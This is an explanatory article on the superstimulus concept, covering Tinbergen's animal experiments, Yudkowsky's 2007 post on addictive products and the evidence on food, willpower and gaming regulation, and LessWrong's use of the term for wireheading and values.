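# Superstimulus: Yudkowsky's 2007 post and the term's use in debates about values, wireheading and persuasive AI

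## Exaggerated stimuli in animal experiments

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is a stimulus that triggers an existing response more strongly than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, adopted the term in a post of 16 March 2007 about the products that markets sell. The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement, and later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of it.

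The idea is much older than the post and comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Two founders of the field, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and the Austrian Konrad Lorenz, wanted to know what an animal reacts to when it instinctively attacks a rival or begs for food. They built dummies, changed one feature at a time and observed which changes affected the animal's response.

### Sign stimuli

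Tinbergen's *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) reviewed the early results, which showed that innate responses depend on a few features of a situation. Tinbergen called these features sign stimuli. Animals ignored the other features, even ones they could see or smell.

The best-known case is the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males develop a red belly and defend a territory in spring. Tinbergen's group put models into more than 20 occupied territories and found that males attacked crude models with a red underside much more intensely than lifelike ones without red. A red back worked far less well than a red belly, so the position of the red mattered. Lorenz and Tinbergen also sailed a cardboard bird above inexperienced turkey chicks. When it moved in one direction, it seemed to have a short neck and a long tail, like a hawk, and the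 chicks fled or crouched. When it moved the other way, the long tail became a long neck, like a goose's, and the chicks showed only slight interest.

A dummy presents an animal with a cue but not its target. The cue is the perceptible feature that triggers the response, such as the red belly. The target is what the cue used to indicate, here a rival male, and it is what made the response useful.

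Usually several cues act together, and their effects add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they respond best to a model that is dark, close and fluttering. Tinbergen's group found that painting a white, smoothly gliding model dark increased the response as much as making it flutter. If the strength of a response depends on the total, an excess of one cue can make up for the absence of others. Male sticklebacks courted a very crude dummy with a swollen belly more than a complete dead female with a normal one. The dummy still falls short of a superstimulus, which must draw a stronger response than the real thing, because a live female full of eggs has the swollen belly and all the other cues as well.

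### The striped rod and the giant egg

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its end. The rod looks very little like a gull to humans.

*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, tested the effect in a closely related species. The main experiment used 31 chicks, on average about a day old, which had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Each chick was shown three objects in random order: the striped rod, a flat card model of an adult's head in profile, and a card model of the head seen from below. The rod drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds, the profile 17.1 and the view from below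 16.2. In a separate test, chicks pecked at real heads and at models at similar rates, which suggests that the rod's lead was not due to the models being made of card.

The rod drew about 27% more pecks than the ordinary head. This advantage is clear but modest, and the exact percentage is not very reliable, because the same card profile drew 10.4 pecks and 20.1 pecks in two other series of tests. Ross-Smith suspects that the chicks in the second series were pecking more at everything because most of the other models in it were highly attractive.

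To explain the chicks' response to the rod, Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from underneath, where the bill looks narrow and the red spot looks long and thin. The head seen from below was included to test this idea, and it did no better than the profile. The explanation also doesn't account for the effect of the white bands. When Ross-Smith offered ten chicks a plain red strip beside one with three 3 mm bands, they averaged 1.4 pecks at the plain strip and 16.3 at the banded one. Another weakness is that chicks of several gull species whose adults have no red spot also peck at exaggerated models.

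Ross-Smith preferred a different explanation, that the rod resembles food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, and parents bring more soft food of this kind in the first week. In the thesis experiments, chicks chose food items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. Earlier work by Conover and Miller also supports this explanation, since their chicks peeped in front of model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. Even so, Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired.

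In the 1950s and 1960s, the ethologist Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, decorated about 200 fake eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, shape and size mattered most, while colour and the pattern of dots mattered little. Gulls left flat eggs lying beside the nest and had little interest in square ones, but they went to great lengths to retrieve big eggs with rounded corners. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a paper on jellyfish, says that adult birds prefer to sit on a gigantic cubical egg, which seems to conflict with the Groningen account.

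Colour sometimes matters too. Tinbergen found that herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally but threw red objects out of the nest. A gull with a red wooden egg repeatedly started to sit down, then pecked at the egg. The shape triggered one response and the colour another, so making a feature more extreme can also spoil the effect.

Most writers credit Tinbergen with the term. Deirdre Barrett, in *Supernormal Stimuli*, says that he coined "supernormal stimuli", and Ross-Smith traces both that phrase and "superstimuli" to Tinbergen's 1950 paper with Perdeck and his 1953 book. The 1948 review uses neither term, which is consistent with their first appearing in English around 1950. Ross-Smith does not say which term appears in which publication, so it remains unclear who first used "superstimuli".

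### Why a response can overshoot

Natural selection does not correct responses to stimuli outside the range that occurred in a species' ancestral environment, meaning the conditions under which its responses were selected. This explains how evolution could leave a gull preferring an egg too large for any gull to lay. Suppose that gulls' eggs varied between 6 and 8 centimetres in length and that the smallest tended to fail. A gull that always favoured the larger egg would do as well as one that favoured larger eggs only up to 8 centimetres, because neither would ever encounter an egg longer than that.

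This explains why overshooting is possible, but not why it happens so often. One proposal is that these preferences are by-products of how nervous systems process signals and stay hidden until a suitable stimulus appears. Another is that animals carry them over from a different task, such as finding food. Females of several fish species prefer red mates even where the males are not red, perhaps because red marks nutritious food.

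Learning can produce a similar overshoot, which psychologists call peak shift. After an animal has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, it responds most to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. A small model shows how. Say that an animal gets food for responding to an object of size 10 and gets nothing at size 8. Each lesson spreads to similar sizes, and the net response to size x is the difference between them:

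r(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

The first term is the attraction learned at size 10, and the second is the inhibition learned at size 8. At size 10, attraction is at its maximum of 1, but inhibition generalized from size 8 subtracts 0.36, leaving a net response of 0.64. At size 10.7, attraction is only 0.06 lower while inhibition is 0.12 lower, so the net response peaks at 0.70, at a size the animal never met in training. Beyond that, attraction fades faster than inhibition, and the response drops to 0.53 at size 12 and 0.13 at size 14. The shift also depends on how much the attraction and inhibition overlap. If the unrewarded size were 4 instead of 8, the peak would be at about 10.04, almost exactly the rewarded size.

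Some researchers, including Ghirlanda and Enquist, regard peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same. Ross-Smith places them on a continuum from learned to inherited biases. Natural selection shapes an inherited bias much as training shapes a learned one. Responses to stimuli on one side of the natural range failed, and the animal's ancestors never encountered stimuli on the other side.

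A preference for exaggeration can have a limit. When Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks striped rods of seven diameters, making the rod thinner than a bill increased pecking only up to a point. The 1 mm rod drew 13.3 pecks per 30 seconds, the 3 mm and 4.5 mm rods 18.6 each, and the 12 mm rod 15.7.

### Retellings and failures

In an earlier experiment on the natural red spot, Tinbergen showed gull chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one in the original data, although textbooks cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red.

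Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts how this came out. Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and ten Cate noticed that they did not match the published versions. Tinbergen had decided that the result was an artefact, because he had presented the red-patched model more often than the others and the chicks had grown tired of it, so he adjusted the figures. In later publications he described an experiment he had never run, in which every model appeared equally often. A news story in *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the work to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story". Textbooks then repeated the tidy version, as Acronym Required's *Gulled?* points out.

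Some of ten Cate's students suggested doing the experiment properly. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues first repeated the original design, showing the red patch more often than the rest, and red again failed to rank first. When they showed all the models equally often, red ranked first and the others kept the same order. Tinbergen's guess about the cause was right, but he should not have reported it as a result. The striped rod finding is largely unaffected, since it came from a separate experiment and Ross-Smith obtained the effect independently in another species.

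Barrett remarks that animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, but brood parasites are an exception. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick begs with exaggerated calls. In earlier experiments, the calls of one cuckoo chick stimulated reed warbler parents as much as the calls of a whole brood of their own, and recordings made red-winged blackbirds bring more food.

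Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, also expected cuckoo begging calls to increase feeding by barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitise. Over three breeding seasons in north-eastern China, they placed a speaker within 30 centimetres of swallow nests, played swallow begging calls, cuckoo begging calls or nothing, and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. Males made fewer feeding visits when they heard cuckoo chicks than when they heard swallow chicks or silence. Females also fed less, but only when the calls came from cuckoos raised by warblers.

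The size of the drop in feeding is uncertain because the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow ones, and the calls of a swallow-raised cuckoo all came from a single chick, which the team had recorded on a phone. Even so, the results do not support the original prediction. Tian and colleagues suggest that cuckoo calls are adapted to the cuckoo's usual hosts. If so, the same call can be a superstimulus for a warbler and put off a swallow, so one cannot identify a superstimulus from the stimulus alone.

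### From animals to people

Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, makes the best-known case for extending the idea to humans. Barrett argues that people's instincts developed to draw their attention to rare necessities, and that people now manufacture exaggerated versions of them, such as sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed toys and diatribes about menacing enemies. Barrett also sees reason for hope because people have brains large enough to notice the trap and override the instinct.

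The argument is plausible, but it is an analogy. In the gull experiments, the researchers knew the natural stimulus, varied one feature and counted the responses. A sweet drink fits that pattern fairly well, because sweetness is an identifiable cue and sugar content is easy to measure. The cue in a diatribe is much less obvious, and so is the natural stimulus to compare it with. There is direct human evidence for some simple features. In 2006, Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs and found that the portraits had larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips. Their comparison shows what artists exaggerate, but it doesn't show that viewers lose control of themselves.

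A strong response to an exaggerated stimulus does not necessarily harm the animal. Ross-Smith counted pecks, and a chick that pecks at a rod for half a minute loses very little. Ross-Smith does suggest that evolving a bill as exciting as the rod could harm gulls, since chicks would waste energy on it and might not switch to the food. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo loses far more, because the cuckoo chick gets rid of the warbler's own young.

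## The argument of the 2007 post and how its steps have held up

Yudkowsky opened *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* with people who had died after playing online games for days without rest. He explained the term using a candy bar, a retouched photograph of a model and an online game, without naming an ethologist or describing an animal experiment. He argued that companies can reproduce a cue without providing what it signals, and that competition rewards them for it even when customers suffer. He thought customers could not simply refuse, because willpower runs out, and that regulators mostly attended to other dangers. He ended by speculating about falling birth rates.

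### Matching the cue without the target

Yudkowsky wrote that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. Tastiness once indicated healthy food, but manufacturers have matched it with "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset", a phrase borrowed from machine learning. Buyers can taste sweetness but not healthfulness, so manufacturers have less incentive to make food healthy than to make it sweet. The claim about concentration is wrong for individual ingredients, because honey is about four-fifths sugar and rendered animal fat is nearly pure fat. It is more plausible for the combination, since few natural foods are rich in both sugar and fat.

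The model comes from *Evolution*, an advertisement by the soap brand Dove that shows how makeup, photography and editing turn an ordinary woman into a billboard face. Yudkowsky worried that real women damage their health to compete with faces that don't exist, so the harm in this example falls on someone other than the customer.

He guessed at some of the tricks games use: challenges just within the player's reach, rewards at irregular intervals, a score that keeps rising and the company of other players. Researchers have since catalogued such techniques in social media. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a paper on teenagers' privacy and safety settings, cites a review of 43 papers in which Monge Roffarello and colleagues identified eleven designs that capture attention by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It is harder to say what natural stimulus a rising score exaggerates, and Yudkowsky did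 not identify one for games.

Food is the best-tested example. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrially formulated products, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet (Hall 2024). They gained about 0.9 kg on that diet and lost weight on the unprocessed diet.

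Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that the two diets also differed in palatability and in type of food (ravioli versus baked cod, for example), so the trial cannot show that processing itself made people eat more. This objection barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because he blamed tastiness. The participants' ratings are a bigger problem for him, since they found the two diets about equally pleasant.

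Eating speed may explain part of the difference. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed food faster, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained that their guts may have signalled fullness too late. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* describes a 41-person trial of two diets, both about 95% ultra-processed, one made up of foods that people eat slowly and the other of foods they eat quickly. The difference in speed affected how much energy people took in over two weeks. If speed is the main cause, people overeat soft, dense food because they feel full too late, whereas a superstimulus would make them overeat by increasing their desire for the food.

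A reanalysis of Hall's data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, suggests that part of the gap came from how people chose among the unprocessed foods. They filled up on fruit and vegetables, so their meals weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed ones but contained about 719 kilocalories, compared with 830.

Hall designed a second trial to separate the possible causes. He told CSPI, an American consumer group, that it compared one minimally processed diet with three ultra-processed ones. The ultra-processed diets differed in calorie density and in their share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrates with salt. The first half of the participants ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet that was high in both. In October 2025 Hall was still analysing the full results.

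The effect looks smaller in ordinary life. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered minimally processed and ultra-processed diets to 55 adults in England, for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the official guidelines, and people lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Louie points out that nobody dropped out during the ultra-processed periods, while 18% dropped out during the minimally processed ones. People found the ultra-processed diet easier to keep to, roughly as one would expect of a more tempting product.

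Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports on a newer trial in which a single ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. This metabolic difference does not show that people would eat more.

The trials support the claim that manufacturers can make food that people overeat. But they are small and short, and *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* judged the nine it found too flawed and too varied to pool. Nobody has yet shown how much of the extra eating comes from exaggerated taste.

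### Competition past the point of harm

Yudkowsky considered a possible natural limit on how addictive games become. Players who lose their jobs can't pay their subscriptions, so companies might aim for a level at which most people have fun and only a few are harmed. He thought competition would push companies past that level, and guessed that making a game 5% more addictive might win over 50% of a competitor's customers.

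A simple calculation shows how much this guess assumes. Suppose that two firms split a market equally and one then makes its game k per cent more addictive than the other. Let its share of all customers be

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05k))

With this formula, each extra per cent of addictiveness raises the odds that a customer picks the game by about 5%. At k = 5, the firm's market share is 56.2%, so it has taken 6.2 of the rival's 50 percentage points, or about 12% of the rival's customers. To take half of them, it would need three quarters of the market, which requires k = ln 3 / 0.05, or about 22. For the guess to be right, the coefficient would have to be about 0.22 instead of 0.05.

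The 0.05 is arbitrary, and nobody has a scale for measuring a 5% increase in addictiveness, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A firm that takes 12% of its rival's customers still gains, and the rival has the same reason to follow. Once it does, they split the market equally again, but both games are more addictive. The argument does assume that customers prefer the more addictive game, and commenters quickly turned to that assumption. One had never bought World of Warcraft, the most popular online game of the time, for fear of becoming addicted, and argued that overly addictive games will lose sales if enough people do the same.

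Another commenter, mtraven, expected games to become safer because killing customers is bad for business, and suggested that companies might build in forced breaks. Gutzeit replied that deaths hurt the industry but not the company. In Gutzeit's hypothetical example, the most popular game kills 10% of its players every year, and a company that launches a more entertaining game with a death rate of 15% still wins the whole market. Gutzeit called mtraven's reasoning an argument from group selection, the mistake of expecting a trait to spread because it benefits the group even though it harms the individual.

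Gutzeit's argument holds if players ignore the risk or the company doesn't pay for it. Others in the thread noted that stories about deaths could scare buyers away or serve as advertising, and that legal liability would make each company pay for the harm its own game caused. Real death rates are also far too low to affect sales much. The harms that matter commercially and socially are lost sleep, work and time, and mtraven largely agreed with Yudkowsky about these, expecting games that were very addictive but not fatal.

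Economists have since modelled both sides of this dispute. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a person first decides which online platforms to join and then divides a limited amount of time among them. A more addictive platform gives less satisfaction overall but makes each additional minute more attractive. For example, satisfaction could be v(a − d), where a is the time spent, d is the addictiveness and v is a function that rises ever more slowly.

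Suppose someone has four hours to divide between two platforms and gets satisfaction v(a − d) from each, where a is the hours spent there and d is the platform's addictiveness. The best division makes a − d equal for both, so if d is zero for both, each gets two hours. If one platform raises d to 1, it gets 2.5 hours and its rival gets 1.5. If the rival does the same, each is back to two hours, but the user's satisfaction from each has dropped from v(2) to v(1). A monopolist would gain nothing by raising d because it would already have all four hours. Competition therefore makes platforms more addictive when time is scarce, as Yudkowsky expected.

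When people have time to spare, the result reverses. A monopolist can raise addictiveness to lengthen use without losing the user, whereas a platform with rivals has to stay good enough to be worth joining. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from extra hours choose no addictiveness. World of Warcraft charged a monthly subscription, so the model fits social media funded by advertising better than it fits Yudkowsky's example. However, the model leaves out renewals, and a hooked player may keep paying for longer.

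Extra hours can also lead to fewer future visits. In an example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a competitor of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, which makes visits longer but less frequent. Instagram may still respond by showing fewer advertisements, which can make its own service more pleasant.

### Willpower as a limited supply

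Yudkowsky argued that resisting any temptation uses up "an exhaustible supply of mental energy", in response to economists' usual assumption that people can refuse a harmful deal. He suggested that evolution kept this supply limited because ancestors with too much willpower might have starved themselves to please the gods. He also thought that resisting a superstimulus would probably drain willpower faster, because willpower evolved to deal with ancestral temptations.

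The idea that self-control is depleted by use was respectable psychology in 2007. Roy Baumeister and colleagues had reported in 1998 that people who had to resist chocolate and eat radishes gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles, an effect they called ego depletion. A commenter on the post cited experiments in which glucose drinks restored self-control.

Large replications have since found almost no effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Some participants did a task that required holding back a habitual response, others did an easier version, and then everyone took a second test of self-control. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used two other procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found a difference of 0.06 standard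 deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a randomly chosen depleted one about 52% of the time.

Some researchers still defend the idea. Dang and colleagues (2021) found a slightly larger effect (0.10) in 12 laboratories with 1,775 participants. In a 2024 review, Baumeister and colleagues argued for a revised theory in which people conserve energy before they run out of it. Laboratory tasks last only minutes, so they provide little evidence about resisting a game every evening for a year.

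Without depletion, Yudkowsky can't claim that each temptation leaves people weaker against the next, and he has no reason to think that superstimuli drain them especially fast. He can still make the more modest claim that resisting is a burden. In a laboratory experiment by Toussaert (2018), between a quarter and a third of participants preferred a menu without a tempting option to the full menu. They included people who resisted the temptation when they faced it, which suggests that these people expected resisting to be unpleasant.

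People who know their weakness can also arrange to avoid temptation. The economist Robin Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias, made this the main point of his reply, *Bias on Self-Control Bias*. He argued that restrictions don't help people who know they have self-control problems and can commit themselves in advance. He cited a 2002 paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin, who concluded that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems plausibly cause severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of them. Hanson doubted that people generally underestimate their self-control problems and suspected that many overestimate them.

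However, people can use such commitments only where they are available. Casinos in many places keep lists of gamblers who have asked to be turned away, but a sweet shop has little reason to set one up. Hanson accepted that markets may supply too few such arrangements and said that regulation could then encourage more. The disagreement depends on how well people foresee their own behaviour. Ichihashi and Kim's result also depends on this, because their users avoid addictive platforms only by seeing the danger before they join.

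### Regulators and games

Yudkowsky wrote that a regulator's career depends on products that fail spectacularly enough to reach the newspapers, so a product that harms many people slightly gets less attention. He did not call for bans. One commenter expected restrictions on games like those on drugs and thought governments would draw the line badly. Another expected attempts at regulation after a prominent enough death, or once everyone knew someone who had lost a job.

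Some of this had already happened. Ichihashi and Kim note that Thailand banned young people from playing online between 22:00 and 06:00 in 2003, and that China introduced a "fatigue" system in 2007 that made games reduce or stop rewards after a certain number of hours. South Korea passed a night-time ban for young people in 2011 and abandoned it ten years later. These rules addressed ordinary overuse, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view of regulators, though news of deaths may have helped bring them about. Governments have also taxed sugary drinks, including Mexico from 2014 and Britain from 2018.

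China went furthest, limiting minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days in 2019, and to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays in 2021. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule with more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts. They counted an account's play as heavy in weeks with more than four hours of play a day on six days, and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high afterwards, an increase the team had decided in advance was too small to matter. The data covered one segment of the industry and did not separate children from adults, so the rule may have affected minors without showing up in the total. The study did not test the stricter 2021 rule.

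How many people need protecting depends heavily on how addiction is defined. In *Addiction*, a survey report on Nick Yee's website about online games, about 40% of players considered themselves addicted to the game they were playing. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder, in effect since 2022, is much narrower. It requires that a person lose control over playing, put it before other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated a prevalence of 3.05%, or 1.96% when they included only studies with stricter sampling.

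Two or three per cent is a great many people, but it resembles the distribution Yudkowsky described for 2007, with most players having fun and a few in serious trouble. He expected the trouble to spread. It is hard to tell whether it has, because studies over the years have used different questionnaires and cut-offs.

### Marketed out of existence

The post ends with what Yudkowsky called an argument from fictional evidence. In Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, the planned extermination of biological humans relies on artificial children who are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones. Yudkowsky wondered whether something similar is lowering birth rates in rich countries, since the market keeps improving the alternatives to having children while changing nappies stays as unattractive as ever. A commenter objected that disposable nappies had made the job easier. Another thought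 that many people want children to continue a family line or pass on their values, and a third replied that artificial children could be made to look like their parents.

Games are probably not the main cause of low birth rates, since rates in Japan, the United States and much of western Europe fell below replacement level in the 1970s, long before online gaming. Cheaper travel or better television could still have contributed, but so could contraception, women's careers and the cost of housing.

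Better evidence would come from places that received a tempting product at different times for reasons unrelated to family plans. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used the gradual spread of a Brazilian television network and found that women had fewer children once its soap operas reached them. But the programmes mostly showed small families, and parents began naming children after the characters, so viewers were probably imitating what they saw. By contrast, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019) found that the spread of broadband in Germany led highly educated women to have more children, possibly because they could work from home.

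Surveys that follow the same people over time could help show whether entertainment tempts people away from families they want or whether they prefer the alternatives, which birth rates alone cannot show. In the first case, people should increasingly end up with fewer children than they had hoped for, while in the second, the number they hope for should fall as well. Soap operas and broadband don't replace a child, so a test of Funk's scenario would need a product that satisfies the wish to raise one, and would have to compare its owners with people who had originally wanted as many children.

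## How LessWrong uses the word for wireheading and fragile values

People on LessWrong came to use "superstimulus" for almost anything that is hard to resist and bad for them. The site's *Superstimuli* page lists 23 posts, dated from March 2007 to July 2026, on subjects including Facebook, free-to-play games and AI girlfriends. The page reserves the word for things people have invented in modern times that gratify a desire more fully than any ancestral stimulus did, while making it harder for people to survive, have children or achieve their other important aims.

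Ethologists don't require a superstimulus to be invented or harmful. Nobody invented the cuckoo chick, and the striped rod did the gull chicks hardly any damage. If harm is left out of the definition, whether a product exaggerates a natural cue stays a separate question from whether using it hurts people. Otherwise, someone who has shown only that a product is harmful can easily assume that it also exaggerates a natural cue. Because LessWrong's definition includes harm, it also rules out a good superstimulus. A user asked in 2023 whether superstimuli are ever useful, but the question made sense only because the user redefined them as things optimised to stimulate some part of the brain.

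The 2018 blog essay *The age of superstimuli* stays closer to the ethological meaning. It defines a superstimulus as sensory input with a large effect on thoughts or behaviour, usually because it amplifies something people evolved to respond to.

### Lotteries, clickbait and epiphanies

The word was already spreading a month after Yudkowsky's post. In April 2007, he answered people who defended lottery tickets as a cheap way to buy a daydream. He wrote in *New Improved Lottery* that if this was the point, someone should sell a ticket that might pay out at any moment over several years, so that the buyer could spend every minute hoping for the phone to ring. The superstimulus tag fits loosely. Hope normally goes with some real prospect of gain, and a lottery supplies it with almost no prospect, but hope is a feeling rather than a measurable feature like the size of an egg.

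*Lotuses and Loot Boxes* (2018) discusses engineered snacks and loot boxes, which are video game purchases with random contents, and argues that companies design both to hijack people's preferences. Loot boxes probably work more like slot machines, through unpredictable rewards, so it is unclear which natural stimulus they exaggerate, as with Yudkowsky's example of online games.

Yudkowsky's *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* (2018) has the tag but doesn't use the word. He suggested that the internet selects ideas for appeal much more harshly than print magazines did, and that sanity suffers once selection is harsh enough. His general principle was that strong selection on a trait can damage something only imperfectly correlated with it.

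To get this result, Yudkowsky needs a trade-off among the most appealing ideas, where a writer can gain readers only by giving up accuracy. An imperfect correlation between appeal and accuracy isn't enough. Suppose that both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The most appealing tenth of ideas would then be 0.88 standard deviations more accurate than average, and the most appealing hundredth would be 1.33 more accurate, so selecting more strictly for appeal would improve accuracy. The trade-off Yudkowsky proposed is that deferring to experts is less pleasant than hearing that all your intuitions are right. Two readers who nominated the post for an annual review wanted someone to investigate whether the damage was real.

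A 2012 post, *Epiphany addiction*, applied the idea to LessWrong itself. It described people who read self-help material, feel a rush of power at each neat realisation and mistake the rush for actual power. One commenter called this a "superstimulus to the cool-idea sensor" and asked what the world would look like if the site's own methods of reasoning only convinced their fans that the methods worked. Another replied that answering this would take a randomised experiment, and that a planned trial of rationality workshops was too small to detect anything but an enormous effect. The comparison is useful because it suggests testing whether the feeling of insight comes with actual power.

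### When the word explains something

*Babies and Bunnies* (2010), by the LessWrong user Alicorn, shows how easily an evolutionary explanation can be made to fit after the fact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed that people evolved to find things cute so that they would look after babies. Alicorn found a photograph of a wild rabbit far cuter than any of a baby, though wanting to eat rabbits would have helped people survive more than finding them cute. Nor would the rabbit look better if it were more like a baby, with bald skin, thumbs or small round human ears.

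Calling the rabbit a superstimulus would explain Alicorn's preference for it only if someone could name the cue, show that the rabbit has more of it than a baby does, and show that changing the cue changes the response. Otherwise, the word just restates the preference.

One commenter listed the usual candidates for the cue, including large eyes relative to the head, round cheeks and a pursed mouth, which would explain why adding thumbs does nothing. Nobody in the thread measured the rabbit for these features, but experiments support the effect of such features in human infants. In 2009 Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to show rounder faces, higher foreheads and bigger eyes, and adults rated these infants as cuter and felt more inclined to care for them.

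Other commenters offered rival explanations. One was that humans may have inherited a response from furry ancestors whose young looked more like rabbits than like human babies, although this doesn't easily explain why people find baby penguins cute. Several pointed out that Dennett's theory never predicted that babies would be the cutest things. If cooing over a rabbit did people's ancestors little harm, there was little selection against it. Some disagreed about the photographs, and one said that Alicorn should have asked parents.

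### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure by acting directly on the reward system or its signal, without the thing the reward was meant to track. The name refers to a wire in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains.

A superstimulus works differently, because it goes through the senses and leaves the response intact. Write the reward from an object x as

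reward = r(c(x))

where c(x) is the strength of the cue that the senses pick up and r is the response to it. A confectioner looks for an x with an unusually high c(x). An electrode sets the reward itself, and no x is involved. The senses and the response therefore limit what a superstimulus can do. People tire of sweets when they are full, and Ross-Smith's gull chicks pecked less at the thinnest rod than at slightly thicker ones. Cocaine, which people sometimes describe as a superstimulus, belongs mostly with wireheading because it raises dopamine levels in the brain whatever the person is looking at or tasting.

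Yudkowsky took up the extreme case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a November 2007 post that links to his post on superstimuli. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them.

Yudkowsky argued against the view that all value comes down to happiness. People usually do what makes them happy, but happiness may be only one of their reasons. Someone who takes a painkiller in order to finish a blog post wants both to be rid of the headache and to finish the post. To show that only happiness matters, one would have to show that nothing else ever counts as a reason, even when people care about the happiness of others. Yudkowsky still thought enjoyment mattered, since he saw no value in a screensaver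 making beautiful pictures in a closed room. He thought a discovery has its full value only when somebody really makes it and enjoys it. He would refuse a perfect simulation even if a pill could make him forget it was one.

One commenter doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for an accomplishment and find none. This is a problem for a pill that has to imitate the joy of a particular achievement, but not for an electrode that produces plain pleasure.

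*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) makes a similar case using the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experience they like. Most people say they would not plug in, but their refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave, and nearly half chose to stay. This result weakens the inference that people who refuse to plug in must value something besides pleasure. It doesn't prove that only pleasure matters, since those who stayed may have valued their friends and projects in the machine.

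In *Sensual Experience*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky regretted that writing a computer program feels less vivid than riding a motorcycle and hoped that people might one day add new senses and brain areas to make it just as vivid. He did not object to intense pleasure as such, but he wrote that the reinforcement people get from taste was now "worse than useless" because manufacturers had learned to imitate tastiness. Some people have probably eaten more than 160,000 potato chips, with very little novelty in any of them. He warned that adding a new sense carelessly could make a dull task just as absorbing.

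This suggests that a harmless superstimulus is a good thing. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky said that he liked chocolate and wished it were less harmful, and that he would accept a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. A chocolate that tasted just as good and did no damage would still exaggerate an ancestral cue, but it is hard to see why anyone would object to it. A commenter on the clickbait post made a similar point about professional sport, which takes muscle-building and status-seeking far beyond any ancestral use and is arguably harmless.

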